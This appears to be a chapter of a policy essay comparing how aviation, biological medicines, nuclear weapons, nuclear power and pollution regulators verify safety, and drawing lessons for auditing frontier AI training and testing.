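The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, reached a milder conclusion about delegation. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that most aviation authorities delegate, and that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently. Its office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, and some of the office's engineers had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft. Boeing had also made MCAS much more aggressive during development without consistently updating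 the safety documents.

The panel also said that an aircraft can meet every regulation and still be unsafe when its systems interact in ways nobody foresaw. The FAA lets a manufacturer certify a modified version of an old design by reassessing only the changed parts and the parts they affect. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that it did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes.

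A law Congress passed at the end of 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it, and allows penalties for companies that put pressure on them. Separately, the FAA took back the final check on each aircraft before delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production faults.

The FAA has since returned that task in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors did the final checks in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two sides' findings were similar and that in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing do all the checks again. This is a sensible way to decide whether to trust a company, because the regulator repeatedly compared its own judgement with the company's on the same kind of work. The comparison was possible because Boeing delivers dozens of nearly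 identical aircraft a month. The FAA could not have done the same for MCAS, which Boeing designed once.

### Biological medicines: keeping the process as it is

An aspirin molecule has 21 atoms, and a chemist can make it by several routes and prove that the result is aspirin. An antibody drug molecule has more than 20,000 atoms and is made by living cells. The cells attach sugars to the protein in patterns that depend on temperature, acidity, nutrients and other conditions, and the sugars can affect how the drug works. People in the industry say that "the process is the product" because laboratory tests can measure many of the drug's properties but cannot show that two batches are identical in every way that matters to a patient.

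Regulators concluded long ago that they had to control the process too. In 1901, 13 children in St Louis died from a diphtheria treatment contaminated with tetanus, and the following year Congress required makers of such products to be licensed and inspected. Today a company must describe its whole process to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It grows every batch from a frozen bank of the same cells, and it must show that repeated full-scale batches fall within set limits. Inspectors visit the plant before approval, preferably while it is making the drug, and return periodically.

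An American company must get approval before making a change to its manufacturing process that has a substantial potential to harm the product. It must give notice of a moderate change and can report a minor one in its yearly summary. An international guideline from 2004 sets out how to show that the drug is comparable before and after a change. The company first compares the two versions in the laboratory. If that leaves doubt, it goes on to animal studies or trials in patients. The two versions need not be identical, but the company has to show that any differences do no harm.

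This handles unwritten knowledge without requiring anyone to write it down. A company may not know why its process works, but the regulator only requires it to keep doing the same thing, as the people who copied the TEA laser's frame did. When the process changes, the duty to compare gives the company a chance to discover what mattered.

Genzyme's treatment for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder, shows how strictly the FDA can apply this. The company had approval to make the drug in 160-litre tanks and wanted to use 2,000-litre ones. The FDA found differences in the drug's sugars, decided in 2008 that the version from the larger tanks was a different product, and required a separate application, which it approved in 2010. AI labs also risk getting a different product when they scale up from small training runs.

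Rivals can't read the file, because the regulator keeps it confidential. A company that wants to sell a near copy, called a biosimilar, buys the original drug, measures it, and develops its own process until the results match closely. Schiestl and colleagues reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2011 that batches of three well-known original drugs had themselves changed noticeably while on sale, probably because their makers had altered the process. Regulators had accepted the changes, and the labels stayed the same.

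The system has also missed a harmful change. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson replaced a stabilising ingredient in Eprex, an anaemia drug it sold outside the United States. European regulators had wanted the old ingredient removed because it came from human blood. Over the next few years, about 200 patients developed a rare condition in which the immune system stops the body making red blood cells. Investigators never fully agreed whether the cause was substances leaching from the syringes' rubber stoppers or clumps of protein. The problem was too rare for any reasonable comparison of the two versions to catch, and it was discovered only because doctors reported it.

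### US warheads since testing stopped

The United States conducted its last underground nuclear test in September 1992. Since the mid-1990s its laboratories have had to judge every year whether the warheads would still work, and, as in AI safety testing, nobody can check the final answer.

The work starts with inspection. Each year the laboratories traditionally took apart about 11 warheads of each type. The reasoning uses the same formula as an audit of training segments. If a tenth of the warheads have a defect, the chance of finding at least one in two years' samples is

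1 − (1 − 0.1)²² ≈ 0.90

Scientists then run simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, and express their confidence as a ratio, M/U. M is the margin by which a warhead's expected performance at some stage exceeds the minimum it needs, and U is the uncertainty in that estimate. If a stage needs 100 units of some quantity and the scientists expect 130, give or take 15, M/U is 30/15, or 2. A ratio near or below 1 would be alarming. The ratio is explicit, but experienced people have to judge how large U is, including some allowance for effects they have not thought of.

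The law assigns this judgement to a named person and has people with the same skill challenge it. The directors of the three weapons laboratories must each write a personal assessment of the warheads, say whether a test is necessary, and use a "red team" to challenge the work. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass the assessments to the president unaltered, so officials cannot soften any doubts. Since around 2010, teams from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design warheads, have also assessed each other's warheads.

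Rival review works better here than most outside audits could, because the reviewers are skilled designers themselves and gain some prestige from finding a mistake. It also depended on the government paying for two complete design laboratories for decades. The two laboratories share some weaknesses, however, because both rely on data from the same old tests and both are losing the people who took part in them, as designers warned MacKenzie and Spinardi.

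None of the conclusions that officials have made public called for a return to explosive testing. That is reassuring, but it is the laboratories' own judgement, not a test result. The best independent check on their simulations comes from the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore built to set off fusion in a tiny capsule. Simulations suggested that it could do this during a campaign that ended in 2012, but the laboratory did not succeed until December 2022. Fusion in a capsule is a different problem from an old warhead, and the designers had real tests to calibrate the warhead calculations. Still, the episode shows that skilled people with excellent computers can be confident and wrong about a system they have not yet made work.

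### Nuclear power: inspectors who stay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at American nuclear power plants in the late 1970s, and placed them at every site after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Most sites have at least two. They attend the morning meeting, read the operators' logs, watch tests and maintenance, and walk through the plant at odd hours.

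The rules on access are unusually concrete. The owner must give resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have, and must make sure that nobody announces an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks.

Residents can observe things that never appear in a report, such as how operators talk to each other when something goes wrong, whether a supervisor welcomes bad news, and whether a repair logged as routine has happened three times this month. They also learn what is normal at their own plant, so they can recognise when a noise or a hurried meeting is unusual.

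Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a layer of stainless steel less than a centimetre thick still held back the water. The leak had lasted for years with resident inspectors on site, and engineers already knew that this acid corrodes that kind of steel. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 2004 that inspectors had known of some warning signs but had not recognised how serious they were.

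Inspectors who live near a plant for years may also start to see its staff as colleagues. The commission limits a posting to about seven years, bars inspectors from owning shares in the companies and restricts social ties with plant staff. But when an inspector leaves, much of that person's knowledge of what is normal at the plant is lost, and the replacement has to relearn it. Evaluators inside AI companies would face the same conflict between staying independent and knowing the site well.

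Whistleblowers have sometimes reported problems that resident inspectors missed. In 2007 a former security manager told the commission that guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. The commission passed the complaint to the plant's owner, which found no evidence. A guard then filmed his colleagues asleep and gave the video to a television station.

It is hard to say how much good the resident inspectors do, because every American plant has them, so there is no comparison group. Reactors did become more reliable, with unplanned emergency shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. But after Three Mile Island the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced operators from other companies to review each plant. Their reports are confidential, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance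 premiums. The companies accept this partly because an accident at any plant would damage them all.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's railways, oil platforms and armed forces use them. They suit complicated technology because the operator has to explain why its particular system is safe, instead of just showing that it follows general rules. Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore after a fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, and has had no platform disaster of that size since.

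A safety case can also look complete and be wrong. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot, poorly insulated pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an independent inquiry, traced the danger to two decades of changes to the aircraft. Engineers had added or extended the hot-air pipe, an extra cooling system and the in-flight refuelling equipment at different times, and together these put fuel near a source of ignition.

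The safety case should have found this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and a further 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer, the ministry, when it handed over the work. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards without properly examining them. Staff at QinetiQ, the independent reviewer, signed off without reading the BAE reports.

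In the passage reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave mainly blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, which turned the safety case into a "tickbox" exercise. The people involved had enough skill to find where fuel could meet heat on that aircraft if they had really tried.

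Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be shorter and that the people who operate a system write more of them. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists succinct, home-grown and "document-lite" among his principles. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. He is probably right, but this doesn't help regulators much, because they can't require an attitude the way they can require a document.

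### Do planning rules reduce harm?

The cases so far are individual stories, but a regulator choosing a rule would also want numbers, and the best ones come from pollution regulation. In the late 1980s and 1990s, 14 American states passed laws requiring factories that used toxic chemicals to study their own processes and write a plan for reducing pollution. Most did not require factories to carry out the plan. These laws are a nearly pure example of management-based regulation.

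Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, before and after the laws. She used records for about 31,000 manufacturing plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register to which factories report their own releases. Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by roughly 30 per cent more than the others. They were also more likely to change their production to avoid creating pollution.

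The effect faded, and after about six years she could no longer detect it. Factories may have found the cheap improvements in their first plan or two and had little left to find, or the plan may have become a form that somebody updated and filed. The data can't separate these explanations, but a regulator should care which is right, because fixing a neglected plan wouldn't help a factory that has run out of cheap improvements.

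Bennear's result also relies on factories reporting their own pollution. A later working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. States that passed these laws may have differed from other states in ways that reduced pollution anyway. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* used programmes' different start dates to address this problem, and again found evidence that they helped.

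Planning requirements seem to be less effective when nobody enforces them. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes Responsible Care, a programme in which the chemical industry's trade association requires members to assess their accident risks, write emergency plans and train staff. King and Lenox (2000) found that member companies were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme had no penalties at the time, so a company with a poor record could join to improve its reputation. This is a worrying precedent for voluntary commitments by AI companies.

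The evidence for inspections is better. California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson used this in 2012 to compare inspected firms with similar firms that were not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent in the inspected firms, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The inspectors were looking for ordinary hazards such as unguarded machines, which a trained visitor can recognise in a day.

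These studies measured pollution and injuries, which happen often enough to count. Nobody could run a similar study of the risk that an AI model helps someone cause a catastrophe, and these results cannot show that planning rules would reduce that risk. But they suggest that a duty to plan can make firms look for improvements they had overlooked, for at least a few years.

### Audits as rituals

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a general form of the Nimrod problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). British governments had begun auditing hospitals, schools and universities as well as company accounts. Auditors could not judge the quality of teaching or surgery, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for judging it, which Power called the "control of control". An organisation can pass such an audit by building a tidy system that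 has little to do with its real work or, worse, by changing its real work to suit the audit. Either way, the public is reassured without much evidence that the work is good, and when something goes wrong, the usual response is more auditing.

Much of the documentation that governments now require of AI developers fits this description. Power warns about what such documents can become, but he does not show that they always do, and his evidence was mostly about how auditing spread, not whether it reduced harm.

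An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, shows that how audits are designed matters a good deal. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of the same chimneys. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution.

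So the audits became a ritual partly because of who paid the auditor. Under the White House Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, which resembles the arrangement that failed. But the Gujarat remedy worked because a second person could measure the same chimney, so it would help more with checking training records than with judging how hard testers tried.

### What the successes had in common

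Downer has since asked why regulators can estimate the reliability of airliners at all. The FAA expects a failure that would destroy an aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No test can establish this. If aircraft fly for T hours without such a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/T per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

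In a paper comparing jetliners with reactors, Downer argues that such calculations cannot work in principle but have worked in practice, for reasons specific to aviation. Manufacturers change designs slowly, aircraft fly an enormous number of hours, and investigators study every crash and apply what they learn to the next design. The estimate for a new airliner is reliable mainly because the aircraft closely resembles the last one. Reactors are too few and too different from one another to provide the same experience.

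Most of the other successes had something similar, and frontier training has little of it.

| | Airliners | Biological medicines | US warheads | Nuclear power | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Mostly | Yes, because the rules restrict changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repetitions | Tens of millions of flights a year | Many batches of each drug | About 1,000 past tests, none since 1992 | More than 90 US reactors, running for decades | Many small runs, few large ones |
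| Known ways to fail | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly for training faults, hardly for dangerous abilities |
| Failures show themselves | Quickly and in public | Often, sometimes after years | Only in parts and simulations | Small ones do | Training faults often do, missed abilities seldom |

Frontier model training most clearly lacks stable technology, because each new model may use different data, a different design and a different mix of post-training. Medicines regulators would treat almost every model as a new product. The basic method of predicting the next token has lasted for years, and some training recipes are becoming more stable, as Marin's and Microsoft's models show. But the changes have their greatest effect on what a model can do, which is what the safety tests are meant to assess.

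Labs get more repetition than it seems, at least in training. A lab runs thousands of small experiments, which can predict the loss of a much larger run but not yet the dangerous abilities of the resulting model. Once a model is public, millions of people use it, which gives the lab more experience of ordinary faults in a week than most industries get in a year. A lab gets no such experience of a model that it uses only internally.

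Engineers now recognise failures such as loss spikes, leaked test questions and faulty shuffles, and can write checks for them. Testers have no comparable list of the ways a model could prove dangerous after a reassuring test. They are like an aircraft engineer who knows that a bird might hit the engine but has never seen an engine break.

These conditions help, but the failures show that they are not enough. People assumed the Nimrod was safe because the design had been flying for decades. Engineers already understood the kind of corrosion that occurred at Davis-Besse. The 737 MAX came from a family of aircraft with an excellent record, and the fault was in the one important part that was new. In each case someone could have found the danger with existing knowledge, but the standard in force did not make anyone look hard enough.

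Frontier training does have one advantage that none of the other industries had. A lab that keeps a model's weights, tools and test logs can let others repeat the tests years later with better methods. No one can fly a crashed aircraft again, and Johnson & Johnson could not recreate the exact batches of Eprex that patients had received.
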